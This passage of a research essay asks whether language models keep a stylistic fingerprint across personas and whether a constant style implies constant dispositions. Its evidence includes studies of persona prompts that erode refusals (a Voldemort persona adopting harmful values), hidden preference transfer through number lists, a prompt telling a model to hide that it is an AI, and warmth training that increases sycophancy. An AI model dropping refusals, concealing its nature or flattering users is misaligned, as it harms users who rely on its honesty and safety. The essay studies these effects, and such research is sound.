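The results on style give less support to the costume theory. Danilov and colleagues found no feature that imposed only the assistant's way of speaking, but they did find features that make writing more vivid and immersed. One of these was active in 4.3% of the assistant's texts, 45% of the teacher's and at least 97.5% of the texts by each of the other three personas. Suppressing it made characters sound like the assistant again. So the assistant's manner seems to be how Gemma writes when these features are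 inactive, and a persona that activates them probably loses much of that manner.

The study could also have missed a style that belongs to the whole network. To focus on differences between speakers, the researchers discarded features that were about equally active in the assistant, the personas and the stories, which is the pattern a network-wide style would produce. The texts were also only 50 tokens long, too short to give much information about the frequency of ordinary words.

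Base models also count against the costume theory. They haven't been trained to play an assistant, yet a classifier can tell most pairs of them apart more than 95% of the time, so a network can have a fingerprint without a default assistant. But this doesn't show that a chatbot writing as a pirate keeps its base model's fingerprint, because post-training changes the style so much that a base model and its post-trained version are easy to tell apart. Researchers could test this by training a classifier on text from several base models and then running it on text that the post-trained versions write as pirates.

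### How an experiment could decide

Sun and colleagues' work on distillation suggests a more direct test. After they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the two models became hard to tell apart. Researchers could have both fine-tuned models play a pirate and then, separately, continue a novel without the formatting that marks a chat.

Without the chat format, post-trained models write much like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without this format, it produced the rest of a computer file that might have contained that sentence, rather than a poem.

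The two kinds of text would separate three explanations:

| Explanation | Telling the pirates apart | Telling the novels apart |
|---|---|---|
| The persona is the assistant in costume | Hard | Easy |
| Fine-tuning changed the network's style everywhere | Hard | Hard |
| The persona replaces the assistant | Easy | Easy |

Here "hard" means the classifier's accuracy would be near 60%, as it was after the fine-tuning, and "easy" means it would be near 96%, as it was before. Real results would probably fall in between, and the researchers would have to check that both models were in character.

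For ordinary chatbots, researchers could use the steering method of Lu and colleagues to push several models away from the assistant character in small steps, measuring at each step how well a classifier identifies them. A steady decline in accuracy would suggest that the fingerprint belongs to the assistant character, while constant accuracy would suggest that it belongs to the network. As a control, they would need to push the models equally far in random directions, because any strong push can damage the text. No published study appears to have run either experiment.

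Some measurements suggest that networks would still differ when steered away from the assistant character. When Lu and colleagues did this, Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma preferred nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally often. These are differences in the choice of character, and the researchers didn't measure word frequencies. They also found that the main dimensions along which personas vary explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in internal activity during ordinary chats. They attribute the rest to content and syntax, which could include many habits that don't depend on the persona.

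### Does a shared lineage count against the network?

A fingerprint is not unique to one network, because a student model can write like its teacher. The fingerprint of a model family can also change from one release to the next.

Models that share a base model can also respond differently to personas. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how far a stated trait, such as a high tolerance for risk, shifts a model's choice between two answers. They compared models before and after post-training to see which of these effects had strengthened or weakened, then used one model's pattern of changes to predict another's. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model, but neither model's pattern predicted the other's changes significantly better than assuming that post-training had scaled every effect equally. These results concern answers,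 and style may behave differently.

A style shared by a teacher and its student is a property of each network, even if both learned it from the same text. Similarly, many people have a Glaswegian accent because they grew up in Glasgow, but the accent is a property of each speaker for as long as they have it, even if they later move away and lose it. Training explains how a habit got into the weights, but once training is over, the weights and the context are enough to produce it.

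A property of the network only has to hold for one set of weights over a stated range of contexts. It doesn't have to be unique to that network or survive an update that changes the weights. Shared lineage is still a problem for attribution, because a habit that several related networks share can at best identify the group.

### The simulator view and its critics

A more basic objection is that the network may have no style of its own. On the simulator view, a language model produces characters, and style belongs to whichever character is speaking. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous Janus (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023). In the strict form of this view, the network is like the laws of physics, which make people's lives possible without steering them towards any goal.

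The simulator view would predict the imitation that Tian observed. After four replies in Sonnet's style, a fifth in the same style is the most plausible continuation, whichever network generates it. A perfect simulator would continue the conversation so faithfully that no classifier could detect the switch, but real networks imitate imperfectly, and because they differ in training, they probably make different errors. A fingerprint could consist of such errors. The simulator view therefore allows for a network-level style that can appear in every persona.

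An experiment by Marks and colleagues gives some support to critics who doubt that post-trained networks are only simulators. The researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to set. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences evidently influenced text that was meant to be the user's.

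One of several explanations Marks and colleagues offer is "persona leakage", in which post-training makes the assistant's traits more likely in everything the network writes. Dumas, in *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, favours the idea that the simulator powers the assistant but the assistant also has some power over the simulator. He compares this with stories by base models, reported by Janus, in which a character writes in a magic book that determines what happens next. The character's words become part of the context, so they do influence the rest of the story.

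A comment on the essay by Marks and colleagues raises the possibility, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*, that large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the existing persona instead of selecting a different one. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy personality look more like a distortion than the trait of a coherent character.

If habits can leak or spread in this way, a fingerprint can belong to both the assistant and the network. A habit that training instils in one character can become a habit of the whole network, and the goblin habit seems to have partly done so. Where a habit started is therefore weak evidence of whether it now belongs to the character or the network.

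### A verdict for each kind of feature

The evidence supports different owners for different features.

| Feature | Most likely owner | Is it network-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Deployed system | No, although a persona can't change how the tokenizer splits a text |
| Glitch tokens | Weights, together with the tokenizer | Very likely, but untested across personas |
| Function words | Weights | Probably, in the sense of a recoverable source |
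| Favoured phrases | Default assistant or a single persona | Sometimes, if the habit has spread |
| Tone | The character being played | Mostly not |

Function words are the best candidates for a network-level style in ordinary prose. Common words distinguish base models, and persona prompts rarely specify how often to use "of" or "but". Classifiers can also identify models across dozens of personas from vocabulary, though researchers haven't isolated how much function words contribute. Whether a model uses them at a constant rate across personas is much less certain, because Saeed and Razniewski's similarity scores lack a comparison between models. Tian also found that a classifier using only 43 measures of style showed the same imitation of earlier replies as the other classifiers, so inconspicuous habits can evidently change with context too.

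Each favoured phrase has to be judged separately. "Certainly!" was probably a habit of GPT-4o's default assistant, because helpful assistants tend to say it when accepting a request. Mentions of goblins became more widespread, but a prompt can still suppress them. The tendency to repeat a few fictional names persists when any particular name is banned, but it is also largely a default.

Tone depends most on the character. In Gemma, Danilov and colleagues found only 5 features for tone at the shallowest depth they examined, but 48 and 36 at the two deeper ones, where the personas became more distinct. The janitor's features included "gritty", and the dog's included "childlike". Where tone does persist across personas, the default assistant is a more likely explanation than the network as a whole. Gemma's dog persona validates the user's feelings much as the assistant does, but the characters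 in Gemma's stories show little sign of this.

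## Do beliefs and choices stay fixed when the style does?

When a language model changes persona, its use of function words probably changes less than its tone. Researchers have measured beliefs, refusals and decisions separately, usually without looking at style. Some of these traits change a lot with the persona, while others change less than the style does.

### What the network treats as true while it plays Darwin

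When a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 asserts that light travels through the aether, it may only be reciting a line, or the network may also have begun to treat the claim as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to distinguish these cases with a truth probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. They trained it by logistic regression on 800 true and 800 false statements. To test a new statement, they ran it through the network and applied the probe to the activity at the statement's last token. They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

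The test needs statements on which the persona and present knowledge disagree. These are examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would agree | Darwin would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of statement in the top row. Both are false, so if a persona raises the score of one kind more than the other, a difference in truth can't be the reason. The researchers used 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 personas, including Marie Curie, Richard Nixon and a generic Victorian spiritualist. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

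With a system prompt, Llama identified itself as the persona every time. The probe scores fell for all kinds of statement, but they fell least for falsehoods the persona would have believed. This happened with all 15 personas, so the prompt somewhat affects how the network represents these claims. But the effect was small, and the scores stayed close to those of falsehoods the persona would have rejected.

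Sturgeon and colleagues also changed the model's weights in three ways. They fine-tuned one version on 300 in-character answers and gave another longer character training that included a written description of the persona's worldview. For comparison, they trained a third on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too (an effect called emergent misalignment). They then presented a false claim as something the model had said and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

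| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim (%) | Reasons from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The first two rows use the same personas and statements. Both kinds of training produce a convincing Darwin, but only the longer one makes him keep his mistaken beliefs. The last row covers different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable.

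In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published, the lightly trained Darwin asserts that the aether carries light. When challenged, he answers "I confess I am no physicist" and withdraws the claim while staying in character. The persona prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, which might explain this answer. But modesty can't explain why models with this light training defended 65% of the true statements that their personas would have accepted and only 14% of the false ones.

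The probe also has weaknesses. It may respond to how plausible a statement sounds as well as to whether the network treats it as true. The falsehoods in the first row scored about 0.38 before the model had any persona, already more than a third of the way to "true", and only 0.05 higher after training. The researchers also placed the statements in the user's message, so the probe measured the network's reaction to a claim rather than its activity while making one, but they report much the same results with the statements in the model's own message. The probe's scores partly agree with the challenge test, in which the lightly trained models defended about 27% of the statements with fairly high scores and 7% of those with fairly low ones.

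The study didn't measure word frequencies, but its Darwin prompt specified Victorian scientific prose, and the sample answers use it heavily. Light role-play therefore apparently changes the voice much more than it changes what the network treats as true.

### Shallow and deep Voldemorts

Refusals can change more than factual beliefs do. The depth score in Personascope combines five measures, including how often the model introduces itself as the persona and whether it stays in character when told to stop acting. Berczi and colleagues also score value drift by combining six measures, most of which concern harmful requests and moral questions. GPT-4.1 scores each answer against written criteria.

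The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort.

| How the model gets the persona | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with a tag that switches the persona on | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also asks for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

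The fourth row has the second-highest depth but less than half the drift of the third. So a model can identify more fully as Voldemort while adopting fewer of his values. The name seems to be enough to make the model take on the identity, while the instruction to answer everything in character adds much of the villainy.

Results also vary by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained an assistant even with the full system prompt, although it rarely refused to say who it was. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character training makes Claude resist new personas.

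A model can adopt a new voice without adopting new values. A short prompt can put GPT-4o into a mystical voice known as Spiral, which scored 0.81 for depth. In this voice, the model refused all 40 harmful requests and wrote one refusal entirely in Spiral's peculiar symbols. The Marie Curie persona was also deep and showed almost no drift. These results partly reflect how drift is defined, because the drift score counts only changes towards harm. A Curie who became more cautious or more devoted to physics would still score near zero.

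No combination had high drift without a deep persona. But all of them started from an attempt to create a character, so they can't show whether values change without one.

The scores also depend on how the questions are phrased. In one test, the tag-activated Voldemort scored 0.80 on a leading question about his relationship to the assistant and 0.00 on an open one. Most combinations had only eight answers per question. The four main versions of GPT-4.1's Voldemort had 32, and a second judging model ranked them in the same order.

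Berczi and colleagues recorded word statistics for each combination but haven't reported the results. These statistics could show whether GPT-4.1 keeps the same stylistic fingerprint when it plays a Voldemort with a drift of 0.09 and one with a drift of 0.64.

### One trait and a choice between two answers

A persona can also be a single trait. To measure its effect on a choice between answers A and B, Zhou and colleagues asked the same question under two prompts that differed only in that trait:

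d = log(p₁(A) ÷ p₁(B)) − log(p₂(A) ÷ p₂(B))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities under the two prompts. Suppose a model picks the risky option 50% of the time for a risk-tolerant person and 20% of the time for a cautious one. The log-odds are 0 and −1.39, so the effect is the difference, 1.39. If post-training doubles it to 2.77, the probabilities might become 80% and 20%.

The study covered 57 attributes, from age and gender to values and daily habits, in seven pairs of open models before and after post-training. The models answered questions that required an opinion, a decision or a social judgement. Their choices clearly changed with the persona. The study also tested how well the size of an effect in one setting predicts its size in another.

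Post-training preserves much of the pattern. Multiplying every effect in the base model by the same number accounts for 64% to 79% of the squared size of the effects in the post-trained model. The rest varies by attribute. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning strengthened the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effects of gender in all three tasks. Using a separate multiplier for each combination improved predictions on new questions by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and by less in the other models.

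Predicting a persona's effects on one post-trained model's choices from its effects on another's is less accurate, with a median of 47%. Personas therefore affect choices in partly similar ways across models, presumably because the models have learned similar things about cautious and reckless people.

Changes to the prompt can matter even within one model. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, multipliers fitted to the old wording predicted the effects less well than newly fitted ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country the person came from, often worsened the predictions less. Context matters even more. In the base models, a trait inserted into a full profile of a person kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. At 5%, the effect of 1.39 in the example would shrink to 0.07, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 52%.

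Little is known about how far these effects carry over to other kinds of task. In five of the pairs, a simple rule with one term for the attribute and one for the task worked nearly as well as separate multipliers, which suggests that post-training changes an attribute's effect in similar ways across the three tasks. But all the new questions came from those same tasks, so the results can't show whether a persona's effect on opinions predicts its effect on programming, for example. The results also can't be compared with findings on style, because the models wrote no prose and the researchers read the probabilities of A and B directly.

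### Wrong answers as a fingerprint

Choices can also identify a model. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice exam questions to test whether two models share an origin. If h(q) is the option that a model picks for question q, its decision region for option d is the set of questions to which it answers d:

R_d = {q : h(q) = d}

Two models have identical regions if they pick the same option for every question. Nobody can ask every possible question, so Stemma uses a small sample that it selects for each source model in four steps:

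1. Put 3,000 questions to the source model, rotating the answer options so that each appears under every letter.
2. Keep the questions on which the model picks the same wrong answer in more than half of the rotations and, on average, prefers it to the alternatives.
3. Discard any on which an unrelated model usually picks that wrong answer too.
4. Rank the rest, favouring strong preferences for answers that the unrelated model seldom picks, and keep the top 40.

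Wrong answers are more useful than right ones for identifying the source model because any competent model may give the right answer. Each question has four options. The test produces 160 answers, and the score is the share that match the source model's choice.

In one example, Qwen2.5 7B and its post-trained version picked the same option on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model agreed with Qwen2.5 on 21. On 40 questions selected by Stemma, the post-trained version agreed with Qwen2.5 on 39 and the Qwen3 model agreed on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma recognised 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly linking at most 1% of the unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions, so these choices often survive further training.

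Zhang and colleagues then tested eleven new settings that changed how the models were used but not their weights. Two were role-play prompts. One said only "You are a teacher." The other described Stephen Hawking and told the model to imitate his personality and hide that it was an AI. The other nine settings changed different instructions, added retrieved documents or varied the random sampling of tokens. Stemma identified 93.5% of related pairs at the same limit on false alarms.

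The researchers don't report the role-play results separately, but their totals give a lower bound. Stemma missed 11 of 168 related pairs. Seven models with two role-play prompts each, compared with two source models, make 28 role-play pairs. Even if all 11 misses were among them, Stemma would have recognised 17 of the 28, or 61%. The true figure is probably much higher, since some of the misses likely came from other settings.

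This fingerprint is closer to a disposition than prose style is, because it consists of what the model chooses under given conditions. But the choices are answers to factual exam questions. In Marks and colleagues' view, a character can't know what its author doesn't, so a Hawking written by a network with a false belief about chemistry will share that belief. The study didn't check how fully the models adopted the two personas, and neither persona has a reason to answer differently. A character who does, such as a liar or a medieval monk, would be a harder test.

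Stemma also favours questions on which the model has a strong preference, which a persona can reverse only by shifting the probabilities a long way. Suppose a model prefers A to B by 90% to 10%, a lead of 2.2 on the logarithmic scale that Zhou and colleagues use. A persona effect of 1.39 in favour of B reduces the lead to 0.81, and the model still picks A with a probability of 69%. Stemma would record no change, while Zhou and colleagues would record a large one. The two studies are therefore compatible, and Stemma's results don't mean that personas generally have no effect on a model's choices.

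One comparison method, LLMmap, identifies a model from its written answers to eight fixed questions. In the same settings, when the source was a post-trained model, LLMmap recognised 45.2% of related pairs and Stemma recognised 96.4%. This is weak evidence that choices are steadier than style, because LLMmap's features mix style with content and eight answers are far less text than most attribution methods learn from.

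### Preferences that pass through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They remove anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5 7B, mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

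Their theoretical explanation depends on this shared start. In a simplified version, θ₀ stands for the weights both models start from, and Δ for the small change that gave the teacher its preference. On any input x, the teacher's output is approximately

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δ

where J(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

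Δᵀ(ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ) = η|J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever x is about. Training on the teacher's numbers can therefore bring the student closer to the teacher's animal preferences. If the student starts from different weights, its J(x) differs from the teacher's, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its preference from a system prompt, because its weights are still the same as the student's. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the network's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar pattern during fine-tuning. When they removed the pattern from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference hardly passed to the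 student. When they reversed the change along the student's own pattern, the student's preference fell by more than half.

This also helps explain which preferences fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the pattern to Qwen2.5 didn't make it favour the animal, and students didn't learn the preference either. The pattern's side effects on numbers depend on the network, so a different network usually learns little from them.

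*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a few "divergence tokens" carry most of the signal. These are the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. The student may also learn a slightly different preference from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in tests with 30 colours, students often came to prefer colours related to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than the favourite itself.

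A shared start helps but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families to compare students of a biased teacher with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

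| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Preferences pass between different models, but weakly when the student is trained only on numbers. Training the student on the teacher's full next-token probabilities transferred preferences more consistently, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, though part of the signal then came from the probabilities of the animal names.

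In an experiment close to stylometry, Tang, Anand and Paulo counted how often the biased teacher began its lists with each number, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random ones drawn at those rates. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, so the frequencies alone transmitted much of the preference there, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so frequencies seem to matter less in those models.

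The evidence is mostly about favourite animals, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student models became worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers also typically question the student in its usual voice, so the experiments don't show whether an acquired preference survives a persona. For example, a student that prefers cats by default might choose a different animal when playing a pirate.

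Few studies measure traits and style on the same texts. The closest is Saeed and Razniewski's work on encyclopedia articles, where content shifted between political personas while function words appeared stable. The table lists the traits covered here.

| Trait | Does it move with the persona? | Did the same study measure style? |
|---|---|---|
| What the network treats as true | Slightly with prompts or light fine-tuning, more with longer character training | No |
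| Defending a persona's false beliefs | Rarely after light fine-tuning, often after longer character training | No |
| Refusals and moral answers | Yes for some villains, hardly for Curie or Spiral | Word statistics recorded, results not reported |
| Opinions, decisions and social judgements | Yes, by amounts that depend on the model and the prompt | No, the models wrote no prose |
| Selected wrong answers to exam questions | Probably little, but only two personas tested and no separate results | Only indirectly, through a method that mixes style with content |
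| Preferences learned from a teacher's numbers | Not tested | No, though number frequencies carried part of the signal |

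## When does a constant style support a conclusion about dispositions?

Since few studies have measured both, anyone who concludes from a model's constant style that its dispositions are constant too is relying on an argument:

1. A model's stylistic fingerprint remains recognisable across personas.
2. So the persona doesn't replace everything in the network that shapes its output.
3. So the model's dispositions also remain the same across personas.

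Researchers have good evidence that a model's style stays identifiable across personas, at least for the personas they have tested. That evidence also shows that a persona doesn't change everything about a model. If several models receive the same persona and the same question, and a classifier can still tell their answers apart, something other than the persona must cause the difference. Hidden instructions could contribute, but in controlled experiments the networks themselves are the most likely cause.

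A constant style across personas shows that a model's dispositions are constant only if whatever keeps the style constant also keeps the dispositions constant. The style alone can't establish this, because whatever makes a network write "of" at a certain rate may have nothing to do with whether it helps a user poison somebody.

### Conditions, manifestations and masks

Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus condition and a manifestation. A fragile glass breaks (the manifestation) when something strikes it (the stimulus condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, in which M is the manifestation and C the condition:

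x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case.

For a model that refuses dangerous requests, C might be a request for help poisoning someone, and M might be a refusal. The model can be disposed to refuse even if nobody ever makes such a request, just as a glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it.

How often a model writes "but" is also a disposition in this broad sense, since it describes what the model would write. Almost any text tests this disposition, though. A thousand-word answer about bread offers hundreds of opportunities to write "but" and none to refuse a dangerous request. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for solubility that applies only to things somebody has put into water, so it leaves open whether a dry lump of sugar is soluble. The answer about bread likewise leaves open whether the model would refuse a dangerous request.

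The simple analysis fails when something interferes between the condition and the manifestation. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis discusses cases in which the encounter that would reveal a disposition also alters it. The table lists three kinds of interference and their possible counterparts in language models.

| Interference | Philosophical example | Possible case in a language model |
|---|---|---|
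| Mask | Packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking | A villain prompt prevents refusals that the model would otherwise make |
| Mimicker | Someone who hates styrofoam tears up a tough dish when he hears it being struck | Software outside the network replaces a harmful answer with a refusal |
| Fink | A device makes a live wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it | A harmful request makes the model drop a lawless pirate and answer as the assistant |

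"The disposition persists" is ambiguous when a disposition can be masked, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. A villain prompt doesn't change the weights, so one can say that the network is still disposed to refuse and that the prompt only masks this. In that sense, every disposition of the network survives every persona, and no stylistic evidence is needed to show it. Some philosophers would instead say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. On this view, the model is disposed to refuse only without the villain prompt. Under either description, the practical question for a user talking to the villain is whether the model would refuse with the prompt in place.

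An account by the philosophers Manley and Wasserman suits language models better. On their view, a thing has a disposition if it would show the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the cases that meet the condition, which allows for exceptions. *Minkish dispositions* similarly discusses dispositions that a thing has even though it might not display them when the condition arises. A model that samples its words at random fits this description, because it may refuse a request 95 times out of 100 and comply the other five.

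Short tests are therefore weak evidence. Even if a model refuses 20 harmful requests in a row under some persona, its true refusal rate could be as low as 86%, because a model with that rate would refuse all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Many philosophers also accept multi-track dispositions, which manifest in different ways under different conditions. Honesty is plausibly one, since it includes correcting a user's false belief, admitting ignorance and reporting one's own mistakes. A persona might change one of these behaviors without changing the others. A claim that "the model stays honest" therefore has to specify the conditions, just as a claim about style has to specify the range of personas.

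### What persona prompts mention and what they leave out

Persona prompts rarely specify function words, but they often specify values and conduct, such as a villain's cruelty and contempt for rules. In such cases, the model's style would persist whether or not its dispositions did.

Patrick Juola's *Rowling and "Galbraith"* illustrates variation in function words with a salad fork, which may be "to", "on" or "at" the left of the plate, or "to the left side" of it. Juola knows of no social or cognitive difference that would explain the choice, but individual writers tend to be consistent. In Scientific American, he notes that people pay little attention to such words as long as they understand the sentence. So the features that best identify an author are among those a prompt writer is least likely to think of.

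Values seem to depend heavily on the persona when the prompt names those values. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) combined five language models with five prompts: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. Each of the 25 combinations answered questions and judged pairs of anonymous answers by the others, choosing the one that better fitted a written set of values. Chang and colleagues used these judgements to score each combination. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the language model 21%.

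Chang and colleagues conclude that models have some dispositions that persist across prompts. The 21% of variation attributed to the model supports this, but it may overstate the effect. The shares for model and persona add up to 100%, so there is no separate share for cases where one model responds unusually to one persona, and some of that variation may be counted in the 21%. The large share for personas is to be expected when the prompts name a moral outlook. The study didn't measure style, so it can't show whether the models with the steadiest values also had the steadiest style.

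Traits that a prompt doesn't specify can be more stable. In the encyclopedia articles that Saeed and Razniewski studied, political personas changed the framing far more than the factual accuracy, and none of the prompts asked for more mistakes. The extra premise is therefore more plausible for dispositions that the persona doesn't mention.

Beckmann and Butlin understand a persona as a coherent set of dispositions. Certain patterns in the network's internal activity, called persona vectors, switch these dispositions on. They see no obvious alternative place for coherent values in a language model. If they are right, a new persona can bring new values while the network's habits with prepositions stay the same, so a constant style does not by itself show that the values are constant.

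### How much should a constant style change one's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change one's confidence in a hypothesis. Let D mean that a model's dispositions persist across a set of personas, and S that its style does:

P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

Before looking at any text, somebody thinks D is as likely as not, so P(D) is 0.50. Since the style would probably persist in either case, invented values might be 0.95 if the dispositions persist and 0.90 if they don't:

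P(D | S) = (0.95 × 0.50) ÷ (0.95 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.475 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 0.51

If the probability of a constant style is 0.95 when dispositions persist and 0.90 when they don't, observing a constant style raises the probability that they persist from 0.50 to about 0.51. Collecting more text makes it more certain that the style is constant, but it can't raise the probability further because it doesn't change the 0.95 or the 0.90. A change of style would be rarer but more informative. Its probability would be 0.05 if the dispositions persist and 0.10 if they don't, so observing it would lower the probability that they persist from 0.50 to 0.33.

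Other observations could tell us more. The table uses invented probabilities and again starts from 0.50.

| Observation | Probability if dispositions persist | Probability if they don't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The style persists under ordinary personas | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| The style persists although the persona asks for a different one | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| The model refuses a harmful request while playing a villain | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

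A style that persists against instructions is better evidence because the model may be resisting the whole persona. A model that mostly remains the assistant, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when asked to play Voldemort, will probably keep the assistant's values too. A single refusal is still stronger evidence than either kind of constant style. With these figures, matching one refusal would take 28 independent observations of a constant style under ordinary personas, and texts by the same model aren't independent.

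Supporters and critics of the inference disagree mainly about the 0.90, the probability that style stays constant when dispositions change. If style rarely survived such a change, that figure might be 0.30, and a constant style would raise the probability of unchanged dispositions from 0.50 to 0.76. Measuring the figure requires personas known to change a model's conduct, such as Berczi and colleagues' versions of Voldemort.

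### What stylometry revealed about J.K. Rowling

Human authors also write in other people's voices. In 2013, the Sunday Times received an anonymous tip that J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. The newspaper asked Juola to compare it with one novel each by Rowling, Val McDermid, P.D. James and Ruth Rendell. He divided the book into 11 sections and, for each of four features, counted how many sections were closest to each author.

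| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| The 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sequences of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of neighbouring words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling came first or second on every feature. Juola estimates that a randomly chosen author would do this about one time in 16 if the four tests were independent. He says the result suggests that Rowling was the author but doesn't prove it, since someone else could have written like her. Rowling confirmed that she was the author less than a day after the newspaper approached her agent.

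The choice of comparison texts matters in such tests. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same author?* (2024) criticises a word-frequency table that comes with a popular stylometry program and lets users repeat the attribution. The other authors in the table aren't modern and wrote in a different genre, which could make any two recent novels look alike.

Juola's analysis of word lengths and word pairs helped to identify Rowling as the author, but it can't show anything about her values, such as whether she is generous or would lie to protect a friend. The detective and the murderer in her novel don't have the same values just because she wrote both characters' lines.

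Novelists often give each character a distinct way of speaking, or idiolect. Barbara Kingsolver's *The Poisonwood Bible* has several first-person narrators, and a reader of Juola's article asked whether stylometry would show that they are more alike than they seem. If it did, that would be evidence that one author wrote them all, but the narrators could still disagree about everything that happens to them.

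This inference is harder for language models than for novelists. Rowling has a life outside her novels, so a biographer could investigate her own values. A chatbot normally answers as some character, even if only as the default assistant, so researchers may have no comparable evidence of the network's values as distinct from the assistant's.

### Does shared training connect style and conduct?

A supporter of the inference can reply that training shapes both style and conduct, so the two should go together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) provide experimental evidence for a connection in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had each of the model's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the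 original models.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, on questions about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, so warmth had apparently made the models more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on colder versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. System prompts that asked for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

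The experiment is good evidence that training a model's style can change its conduct. However, the models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so not every disposition changed. The rewriting may also have changed more than style, because a warmer reply can easily contain a little more agreement. Warmth is also conspicuous, and people associate it with kindness and tact, unlike the rate of "of" or "but", so the result doesn't show that function words are connected with honesty.

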